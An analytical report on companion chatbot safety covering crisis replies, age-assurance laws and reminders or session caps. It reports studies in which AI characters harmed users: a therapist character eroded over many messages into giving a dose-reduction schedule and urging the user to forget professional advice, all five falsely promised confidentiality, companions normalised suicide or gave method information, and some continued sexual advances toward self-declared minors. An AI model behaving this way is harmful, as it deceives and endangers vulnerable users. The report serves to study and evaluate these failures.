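Hengesbach and Winters describe a trial of five popular Character.AI characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. A researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can bring depression back, so the trial tested a danger related to suicidal crisis, though it did not include such a crisis.

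When the user first thought of stopping the drug, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor. Fifteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery. It then again recommended a doctor's guidance, but after another 29 messages it gave the user a schedule for reducing the dose. Later, when the user mentioned that a psychiatrist favoured the drug, it wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character resisted longer but also offered a plan. All five characters falsely promised that the conversation was confidential.

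As in a long, dark role-play, a hundred messages that sympathise with stopping a drug make further sympathy more likely. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Hengesbach and Winters said that in long conversations "what is natural is swayed by what's already been said". OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

The trial can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of persuasion, because the user kept pressing the same point. It also included only one conversation with each character. In a better test, researchers would ask the same dangerous question at the start of some conversations and after a hundred messages on neutral subjects in others.

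Liao, Li and colleagues' finding that companions misbehaved in 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange ones doesn't settle the matter either. Longer conversations contain more replies that can go wrong. If every exchange carried an independent 9.8% risk, the share of seven-exchange conversations with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ ≈ 0.51

The actual share was much lower. Long tests therefore catch failures that short ones miss, but this result doesn't show that the safeguards weakened as the tests went on.

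### Companions in a simulated crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues tested crisis replies most directly, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. Their six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow, all with backgrounds set in Singapore. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. GPT-5.4 counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The table shows the average number of instances per conversation for five of the eight chatbots.

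| Chatbot | User with suicidal thoughts | User with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI best friend | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The companions did worse when the danger was greater, while GPT-5.5 did better. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average, at 1.4. Crisis-referral coverage in the study was 5.4% for the companions and 82.9% for the assistants.

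Chatbots that detected a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harm. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. The scoring may explain part of that drop, because a conversation did not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about a plan.

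The exact counts may be off, because the six experts who reviewed the definitions of harm did not check GPT-5.4's judgments of the conversations. Two of the six also disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most when companions faced a user with a plan. Still, the definitions alone cannot easily explain the large gap between the companions and the best assistants, because GPT-5.4 judged both by the same rules.

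### When the user refuses the hotline

A scripted message that gives a phone number and ends the chat may feel like rejection, particularly from a companion the user regards as a friend. People who expect such a message might also hide their suicidal thoughts, which would leave the app with nothing to detect. Both effects are plausible but remain conjecture. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) write in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that researchers have yet to test which kinds of continued conversation best help people seek help.

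Firmer evidence shows that referrals often fail. When a search engine shows crisis-line information to people searching about suicide, only a minority call. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help.

Nepal and colleagues tested whether chatbots keep recommending help after a user refuses it. In 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, as California now requires of companion chatbots, but they differed in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

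Chatbots that kept repeating the referral did not necessarily keep checking on the user. Once the user had changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely mentioned outside help again. Chatbots that stopped repeating the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

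Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after the user had refused it, only 173 (2%) asked why. Someone who fears that a hotline will send the police needs a different answer from someone who can't speak without being overheard. Suicide-prevention training for laypeople teaches them to ask about such obstacles, and a chatbot could ask about them too.

These assistants had no persona, and the scripted user could neither feel rejected nor change their mind. Companions may respond differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations and found that when users were vulnerable, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika asked questions and stayed present. Replika's approach may be what a lonely person wants, but the study doesn't show whether either chatbot's replies helped anyone.

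### The case for handing over at once

Many people would say that an unqualified system should end the conversation. A companion chatbot can't examine or visit someone, and it has no clinical training. The American Psychological Association advises people not to rely on chatbots for psychological treatment. Each further reply is also another chance to do harm. In 170 of Liao, Lim and colleagues' 240 companion conversations with a user who had a suicide plan, at least one reply glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave information about methods. Even a kind reply might persuade someone to stay with the chatbot instead of calling a person who could come over.

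This strongly supports giving an immediate referral and ending the role-play. It gives less support for ending the chat, because a phone number on a screen doesn't connect the user with anyone until they call. If they won't call, closing the conversation may leave them alone. A chatbot could give the number at once and then keep talking under strict rules, asking whether the user is safe and what makes it hard to call.

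Judging by these tests, Character.AI's characters and Replika would probably have done less harm by showing a short message and stopping. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave far fewer harmful replies, so the case for letting them continue the conversation is stronger, though even they gave at least one harmful reply in almost half of their conversations.

Two founders went further and withdrew their chatbot. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Anthropic's Claude to build characters that chatted with people on Instagram, free at first and then for a few dollars. The most promising was a tarot reader, which they intended as entertainment. They decided to shut it down after thousands of messages arrived and they noticed that some users were close to homelessness, others expressed thoughts of self-harm, and a few chatted incessantly.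 Their project was tiny, so they had much less to lose than a company with investors and millions of users.

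## Age limits and the laws on companion chatbots

Character.AI also withdrew its chatbots for safety reasons, but only from users under 18. An age limit is an imprecise guardrail because it restricts users by age, regardless of what they say to the chatbot or how well they are coping. It also requires the company to find out how old its users are.

### Why minors might need different rules

The usual argument for age limits is that teenagers are still developing. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, explains that the part of the brain that helps control impulses and emotions is still maturing in adolescence. So are the reward systems, which may make teenagers easier to manipulate. Teenagers are also still learning how relationships work, so a 15-year-old whose first romance is with a character that never disagrees may expect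 the same from people.

This makes greater harm to teenagers plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. JCOTS found documented harm to both adults and minors, but little research on minors. Researchers have studied social media for much longer, yet a 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and key studies found only a small negative correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their wellbeing. JCOTS still recommended legislation, because some individuals have suffered extreme harm and good evidence takes years to gather.

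The evidence that companions respond badly to teenagers in trouble is firmer. JCOTS describes a 2025 test of 25 chatbots in which simulated adolescents disclosed suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companions. But adults in a crisis also need good replies, so this supports improving companions for everyone as much as it supports an age limit.

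Estimates of how many teenagers use companions vary widely. Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, but the Pew Research Center found that only 9% used Character.AI. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 8% of children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion. The surveys probably counted different things. In a British survey that JCOTS cites, 79% of teenagers had used a companion, but the companion most of them preferred was ChatGPT.

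### Finding out a user's age

Companies have several methods of age assurance, and the ones that are harder to fool generally require more personal information.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | What the user reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a birthday | Children can lie | Very little |
| Estimation from behaviour | Software guesses from chats and other activity | Adults and teenagers often like the same things | Private conversations |
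| Estimation from a face | Software judges a photo or video | People near the limit can look older or younger | An image of their face |
| Identity document | The user uploads a passport or licence | Some people have no document, or borrow one | Name and exact age |
| Age signal | The phone passes an age bracket to the app | The age entered on the phone may be wrong | Only the bracket |

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could recognise a child from conversation alone. Its 1,050 experiments used scripted messages, many of them spelled as a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11 might spell them. When a message stated the user's age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When messages only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a favourite cartoon, accuracy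 rose from 19% to 42% as the hints accumulated.

The companies' policies barred children under 13, except Google's, which allowed them with a parent's consent. Yet none of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some answered in childish language while insisting that the user was not a child. So the chatbots often had enough information to recognize children, but the companies had not made them use it to block them.

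Teenagers are harder to tell from adults. The researchers behind *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had a language model judge whether someone aged 13 to 17 had written a Reddit post. In a check of 1,000 posts, it found 74% of those labelled as teenage, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. Suppose that a companion app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and that its software makes mistakes at the same rates:

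minors missed = 100,000 × 0.26 = 26,000

adults flagged = 900,000 × 0.016 = 14,400

Catching more minors would mean flagging more adults. The company would have far more text from each user than a single post, which should help, but a teenager who knows about the check can avoid mentioning school. Companies also have evidence besides what users write. Georgetown Law's *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), which examined Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok, lists age-related data in network traffic among the signs that can reveal a minor.

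The 14,400 adults would then have to prove their age, perhaps with a face scan or a passport. Sharing these is more sensitive with a companion app than with an online wine shop, because the company may also hold the user's sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts. One Reddit user quit a platform that asked for a face check, for fear of being hacked or identified. An age signal reduces this problem, since the app learns only that the user is, say, over 18.

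### How Character.AI excluded minors

Character.AI gave teenagers a separate, more restricted model in December 2024. On October 29, 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit.

Character.AI planned to identify minors with its own software and outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking firm. If these left doubt, it could ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that the company would at first judge users' ages by the type of character they chose. This method could easily misclassify an adult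 who enjoys characters from a school drama as a teenager.

Teenagers could still reread their old chats and generate images. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* lists the planned replacements for chat, which were tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. These kept some of the app's creative side but not the private conversation many teenagers had come for.

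It is unclear how well the ban works. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks as soon as the company announced them. Australia's eSafety found that Character.AI had no meaningful age check there when eSafety's inquiry began in October 2025, and that the company introduced one in early 2026. The count of 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors excludes minors who gave an adult age. Character.AI has published no error rates, and there seems to be no independent test of how many minors still get through.

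Meta also blocked teenagers from using its AI characters until it had a revised version. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, the block included people Meta's software had flagged as minors, even if they claimed to be adults. Blocked users could still use Meta's general assistant.

### What teenagers did with companions

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% of the users had created characters of their own. They used the characters to calm down or feel better, to experiment with stories, and to work out who they were. The researchers warn that adults may mistake play for distress, since a teenager who torments a fictional villain may be having fun. The users studied were unusually keen, and people are unlikely to disclose a serious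 problem on a public server run by the company.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* gives a darker picture, based on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged were probably written by teenagers. Some users practised telling a crush how they felt, tried out new pronouns, or described their panic through a scene because they couldn't explain it directly. Others felt guilty about liking someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. One had a panic attack when they found the site down, and another sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in a chat or in real life.

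About 1,730 of the posts, or 44%, were about problems such as guilt, trouble at school or loss of control. The researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse, so the 44% can't be applied to teenage users in general. Together the two studies show that the same app can be a writing tool for one teenager and a compulsion for another, but they don't show how many teenagers are in each group.

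Parents see only part of their children's chatbot use. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in forums for parents and for teenagers. The benefit teenagers mentioned most was emotional support and companionship. Some parents valued the lack of social pressure for children with autism or attention problems, and one said their five-year-old spoke more fluently with an AI than with other children. Another parent found that a chatbot had encouraged their daughter towards suicide.

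### Limits on sex or no chat at all

Some of the Reddit users in *A Responsive Present* supported keeping sexual material away from younger users but objected to age limits that also took away comfort and creative writing. One had used an app to manage their mental health but, as a minor, could no longer do so. Users also asked for alternatives and time to adjust, and Character.AI gave them less than four weeks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call its ban "a much-needed intervention" but note that several users described it as "absolute hell".

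Narrower limits work only if the chatbot follows them. In the same Reddit posts, one user reported that a character continued its sexual advances after they said they were underage, and another said that a character they had asked to act as a parent kept turning the relationship sexual. It is unclear whether either was using Character.AI's restricted model for teenagers. Even a perfect sexual filter would not help someone who stays up all night talking to a character. Removing chat altogether deals with both problems, unless the teenager finds another chatbot.

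No published study seems to have followed the teenagers excluded by Character.AI's ban. Do and colleagues included the ban among their 30 disruptions, but they studied Reddit posts, not which apps people moved to. ChatGPT is an obvious destination, since 59% of American teenagers were already using it, according to Pew. Judging from the test of 25 chatbots, teenagers who moved to an assistant would probably get better replies in a crisis. Those who moved to a smaller companion app might be worse off, since eSafety found that two such apps, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. The ban could therefore have made teenagers safer or less safe overall, and Character.AI's records can't show which.

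### What the laws require

Italy acted first, and its case shows how weak an age check can be. Its data protection authority issued an emergency order against Replika in February 2023 and told Luka that June to add an age gate, among other changes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that users could get past this gate by giving a false age over 18 and then editing their profile, with no further check. The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It also objected to problems unrelated to age, such as a privacy policy available only in English.

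Most of the newer laws regulate the chatbot's behaviour as well as access to it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol. Ten add protections for minors, generally against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer. The table shows how far the rules for minors differ.

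| Law | In force | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure, break reminders and measures against sexual content |
| China, Interim Measures | July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives; a special mode with controls for guardians |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | No use of a dozen "unsafe" features |
| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion that could foreseeably cause listed harms |
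| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly July 2027 | Risk assessments, audits, parental controls and protective defaults |

Under SB 243, the extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have an incentive not to find out. Most of the other state laws also apply when a company has reason to know. Colorado also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this where there is a risk of sexually explicit content.

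Under Adam's Law, signed on September 10, 2026, companies no longer benefit from not knowing their users' ages. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For apps, it can mostly rely on an age signal that another California law requires phones to send, though the signal may be only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the phone. On the web, a self-declared age will not be enough. Draft rules would accept face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor.

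A company that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, turn off long-term memory by default and submit to independent audits. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. A company that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age-check requirement and publish how it does so. The law therefore gives companies a financial reason to exclude teenagers, as Character.AI did, even where a safer version might have served teenagers better.

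Connecticut's law may have a similar effect. It forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, however small, so a cautious company might conclude that it can't offer minors a companion at all.

New York's S9051B, signed on October 28, 2026, regulates the chatbot's persona most closely. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), companions may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. The law also bans flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement of secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The attorney general can sue, and a court could shut down the chatbot or order the company to destroy data. The finding that warmer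 models endorse more false beliefs supports acting against flattery, but there is less evidence for banning chatbots from claiming to have emotions.

China's rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults. They require companies to identify minors and to let people appeal if the software wrongly classifies them as minors. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies' responses differed. Xingye, a companion app, kept running, but its minor mode required a guardian's details, offered fewer characters and restricted access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Qwen, Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew user-made characters from adults as well as minors. Some users took the continued operation of Xingye and similar apps as proof that these withdrawals were a business choice. The researchers caution that the timing of the withdrawals doesn't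 show that the rules caused any particular one.

Other countries focus more narrowly on sexual content. Australia requires companion chatbots either to prevent it or to check users' ages, and companies that defy an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Chub AI withdrew from the country after eSafety's inquiry. According to the law firm CMS, the British government plans to require proof that a user is over 18 before a chatbot enables sexually explicit features, but would not bar teenagers from mainstream chatbots. Some of the Reddit users wanted a similar rule.

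### Congress and the courts

Congress has not passed a law on chatbots. By August 2026 the House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to give minors crisis information and break reminders. The GUARD Act, still at an early stage, would ban minors from AI companions and require every user to verify their age. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers. President Trump has discouraged states from regulating AI, but his executive order exempts child safety, which helps explain why so many state laws focus on minors.

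States have also sued under older consumer protection and licensing laws. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. These cases could affect both companions and assistants, and courts could decide them without ruling on whether a new age limit is lawful.

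### Costs to adults and to free speech

Age limits meant to protect children also affect adults. If a company in California decides not to check ages, its adult users will get the version designed for children. An adult who has had a companion for several years could then find its long-term memory switched off by default, which might upset them much as earlier changes upset Replika's users. If the company does check ages, the adult has to give up some privacy to keep the companion unchanged. Age signals make this choice easier, except for people who use a web browser. The Californian laws also don't make it any less annoying for a 30-year-old when the software mistakes them for a 16-year-old.

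The free-speech objection, as JCOTS sets it out, is that the First Amendment may protect a chatbot's replies as expression and may also give users a right to receive them, whatever their source. US law has long allowed tighter restrictions on sexual material for minors, so rules against it are probably the safest from challenge. New York's ban on flattery is more open to challenge because flattery can be hard to distinguish from an honest opinion, as when a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that the opening of her story is excellent. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to enforce. In August 2026 JCOTS thought it too early to tell whether anyone would challenge the state laws on free-speech grounds.

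Precaution is a good reason to keep sexual content and manipulation away from minors, because they lose little if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. It is a weaker reason to end all conversation with them, since isolated teenagers may lose a source of comfort and nobody knows what they use instead. As with Replika, users who are already attached are likely to be hurt most. Companies could refuse new minors at once and give existing users longer to leave, with stricter filters in the meantime, but this would expose some of them to the danger for longer.

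## Reminders, breaks and time limits

A company that doesn't want to exclude anyone can interrupt chats to tell users they are talking to a machine, suggest a break, or end the session. Each measure rests on a different assumption about the user's problem, though people often discuss them together.

| Measure | Example | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A banner with the words "This is an AI" | They have forgotten this, or never quite believed it |
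| Break prompt | A message after an hour of chat | They have lost track of time and would stop if they noticed |
| Session cap | The app closes the chat after a set time | They can't or won't stop by themselves |

California requires companion apps to show a combined notice and break prompt at least every three hours to users they know are minors. If teenagers chatted less as a result, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the notice and how much to the break prompt.

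### XiaoIce's timeout

XiaoIce's engineers used a time limit years before these laws. Besides the Chinese record of 29 hours and 33 minutes, they had found a text conversation in the United States that lasted almost 24 hours, and had checked that the users were people, not bots. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they set a 30-minute timeout on each session "for the sake of the user's health", to force people to take small breaks. They didn't report how long the breaks were or whether the timeout existed during the record conversation. If it did, the user may have come back after as many as 59 timeouts.

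The 30-minute timeout probably affected very few people. The record conversation ran at about four turns a minute. At that pace, XiaoIce's average session of 23 turns would last less than six minutes, and a user would need about 120 turns to reach the timeout. Microsoft could therefore interrupt its heaviest users without losing much of the engagement it was trying to maximise.

XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed when someone started a long conversation at 2 a.m., and invite them to come back in the morning. But it did not reliably help people get to sleep. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as an example of empathy, a woman waiting for a late train says good night, and XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. It soon suggests bed, but the two continue for more than 30 exchanges. When she says good night again, XiaoIce remarks that it is almost time to say good morning.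 The engineers were also proud of a sheep-counting feature that had become "an intimate midnight companion" for thousands of people. They published nothing on whether the timeout or the bedtime suggestion helped anyone sleep.

Their rule was that users should stay in control unless the system detected that they might harm themselves or someone else. They described one possible exception, a user who was cutting herself off from the world by talking only to XiaoIce. In practice, this rule lets the company define harm and use its software to identify who is at risk. The software has very little information about a user's life, so it may not distinguish a nurse who has just finished a late shift from a student who has an exam at nine. Microsoft also treated long conversations as a success, which gave it a reason to recognise harm only in extreme cases.

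Users could instead decide in advance when to stop. A student who wants to be asleep by midnight could set a limit in the afternoon and have the app enforce it that night. This would respect her judgment but wouldn't help someone who sees no problem with staying up.

### Users who already know

The theory behind notices is that people who remember that a chatbot has no feelings will become less attached to it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found lower wellbeing among people who disclosed more to chatbots they used for companionship. It recommends that any system that encourages such disclosure make clear that it is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association also favours notices, according to Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*

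One objection to reminders that a chatbot is artificial is that most attached users already know. The woman waiting for her train told XiaoIce that she knew it was a bot and was still glad of its company. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same attitude in online discussions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found that teenagers who knew a companion was artificial could still feel guilt, obligation and grief.

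Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who has studied Replika users, told Kokal that people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. These people already accept that the chatbot isn't human, so a reminder may not change how they feel.

### Experiments on notices

Labeling a chat partner as an AI can change how people respond when they would otherwise think it was human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers with a stranger to questions designed to build closeness quickly. The stranger's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and some by a language model playing invented students. The researchers told participants, sometimes falsely,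 that their partner was a human or an AI. Participants who thought it was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, but they still felt some closeness.

The effect of telling people that a chatbot is an AI seems to disappear when they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed public policy with a chatbot. One group saw a label identifying it as an AI, another saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, and a third saw neither. Even in the group with no label, 98% knew that they had talked to an AI. The AI label didn't change how persuasive the chatbot was or how warm it seemed, even though 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did make it less persuasive.

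*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested conditions closer to the way people use companions. Each of its 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real problem in their relationships, and the chatbot was inclined to agree with them. In some groups, a banner stayed above the chat throughout. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD) compared with no banner.

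| Banner | Effect on people's view of the chatbot | Effect on feeling understood and cared for |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | None detected (under 0.08 SD on every measure) | None detected |
| It tends to agree with users | Seemed less objective | None detected (0.07 SD at most) |
| It tends to agree, and this can affect users | Seemed less objective; replies rated 0.14 SD worse | None detected (0.07 SD at most) |

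The more explicit warnings made people more critical of the chatbot but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

These experiments suggest that a notice has little effect unless it gives people new information, and that even then it may change their opinion of a chatbot more than their response to it. Companion users might learn more from a notice that the app earns money when they stay than from another reminder that it is an AI. But all three experiments tested a single conversation with an unfamiliar partner. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, one of the groups lawmakers most want to protect. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of repeated notices on people who have had a companion for months.

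### Whether reminders do harm

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue that reminders could make matters worse. They made the case in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They are most worried about reminding lonely people while they are confiding in a chatbot, because being told that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel even more alone.

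They base this partly on research into what they call a "bittersweet paradox", in which people who get support from a chatbot can also be sad that it isn't human. They also cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. They fear that reminding users that they can't be with the chatbot in this reality might encourage such thoughts.

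Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. The researchers also raise a privacy risk, since what people tell a chatbot doesn't have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

None of this evidence comes from a test of reminders. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved in ways that broke the illusion, but a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger is much more disturbing than a line of text above the chat. The final message shows what one person was thinking, but not how a notice would have affected them. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, people wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, the opposite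 of what the argument about confiding predicts, at least among strangers.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could plausibly harm users who already know this, because a familiar fact can still hurt when someone brings it up at the wrong moment. A widower knows that his wife is dead, but a friend who mentioned it every evening would upset him without telling him anything new. This is the best answer to the objection that repeating a known fact seems unlikely to have any effect, good or bad, but it doesn't show how often harm would happen or how serious it would be.

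Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. They want researchers to find out when an app should and shouldn't send them, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want tests of the wording. A notice that appears every three hours regardless of the subject could interrupt a story about dragons or an account of a miscarriage. An app could wait for a lighter moment, but it would depend on software that often misjudges emotional conversations, and some people's conversations rarely become lighter.

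### Prompts to take a break

A break prompt makes more sense for people who know they are talking to a chatbot but have lost track of time. In August 2025, eight months after Character.AI introduced its one-hour notice, ChatGPT began showing people in long sessions a prompt that read "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*.

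The main evidence for targeting long use comes from Fang and colleagues' trial, in which heavier use correlated with dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that this correlation was concentrated among the heaviest users. But nobody in the trial averaged half an hour a day, so a prompt after three hours would rarely or never have appeared. It also wouldn't appear if the student chatted from nine o'clock until 11:55.

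No published trial seems to have tested whether break prompts get people to leave a companion chatbot, or whether those who leave are better off. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting its reminders so that they felt "natural and helpful". It also said it judges success by whether people return rather than how long they stay, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). By that standard, someone who takes every suggested break and returns ten times a day would count as a success.

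Indirect evidence suggests that prompts may lose their effect over time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a two-week study of warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude, cites computer security research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, as well as evidence that interruptions can increase stress. The study was too short to show whether people would keep noticing its own warnings once they were no longer new.

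The evidence from social media is somewhat more encouraging. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite studies in which measures such as goal reminders, time limits and lockouts reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though they also annoyed people. This evidence is also indirect, because people who are glad to be interrupted while scrolling past strangers' videos may resent being interrupted while talking to someone they love.

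In Chen and Gero's own experiment, 24 people wrote short texts with chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use, including one that hid its reply after 15 seconds. All six versions made the work slower and more demanding, but people also felt that the result was more their own. The same obstacle helped some participants and hindered others, depending largely on what they were trying to do. The researchers had also considered making people wait a long time for each reply but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion and might feel like a punishment.

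### Ending the session

A session cap is the only one of these measures that works on people who ignore messages. It suits people who want to stop but keep failing, and supporters can also defend it for people who are harming themselves but don't want to stop. The second group will have more reason to resent the cap and look for another chatbot.

There is no good evidence on either group. Character.AI's daily limits for teenagers lasted less than four weeks before its ban replaced them, so its records would be of little use for judging the effects of a lasting cap.

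The closest experiment tested abstinence rather than a cap. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI assistants at once and found that people became slightly less lonely after two weeks without them. A cap on one app would leave the others available. The participants had also volunteered and been willing to accept $40 a week to give up AI, unlike a user whose companion suddenly stops responding.

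One of their results also weakens the case for limiting hours. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but those with older ChatGPT accounts did, perhaps because it had become part of more of their routines. If the same is true of companion chatbots, a two-hour cap may do little for someone who has spent 40 minutes with one every evening for three years.

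The study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on users' reports of their own AI use. Two weeks after the experiment, the abstinence group reported much less AI use than the comparison group. In the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared, the difference was not significant.

A cap might close the chat on someone in a crisis, so the app would need to suspend it when its crisis protocol was active. A sudden cut-off could also feel like a rejection. Advance warning softened the loss in Kim and colleagues' experiment and would cost a company almost nothing, as long as the companion didn't use the last few minutes to prompt the user for more time.

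### What the laws require and what has support

The best-supported measure is having the chatbot answer honestly when asked what it is. This matters most to people who might otherwise think they are talking to a human, such as a young child or a new user who gets an evasive reply like XiaoIce's. Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about this. All the state laws on companion chatbots require disclosure, but Washington's also requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, as Tobey and colleagues explain.

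Some of the state laws also require notices to continue during long conversations. There is no evidence that repeating them makes users who already know they are talking to an AI less attached, and no direct evidence that it harms them. California's break prompts for minors are also untested. They are easy to defend as a simple precaution, but displaying one every three hours does not prove that a company protects anyone from dependence.

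Session caps have the most plausible effect on people who can't stop, and a cap that users choose for themselves has fewer drawbacks than one a company imposes. But both claims rest on theory and studies of other things.

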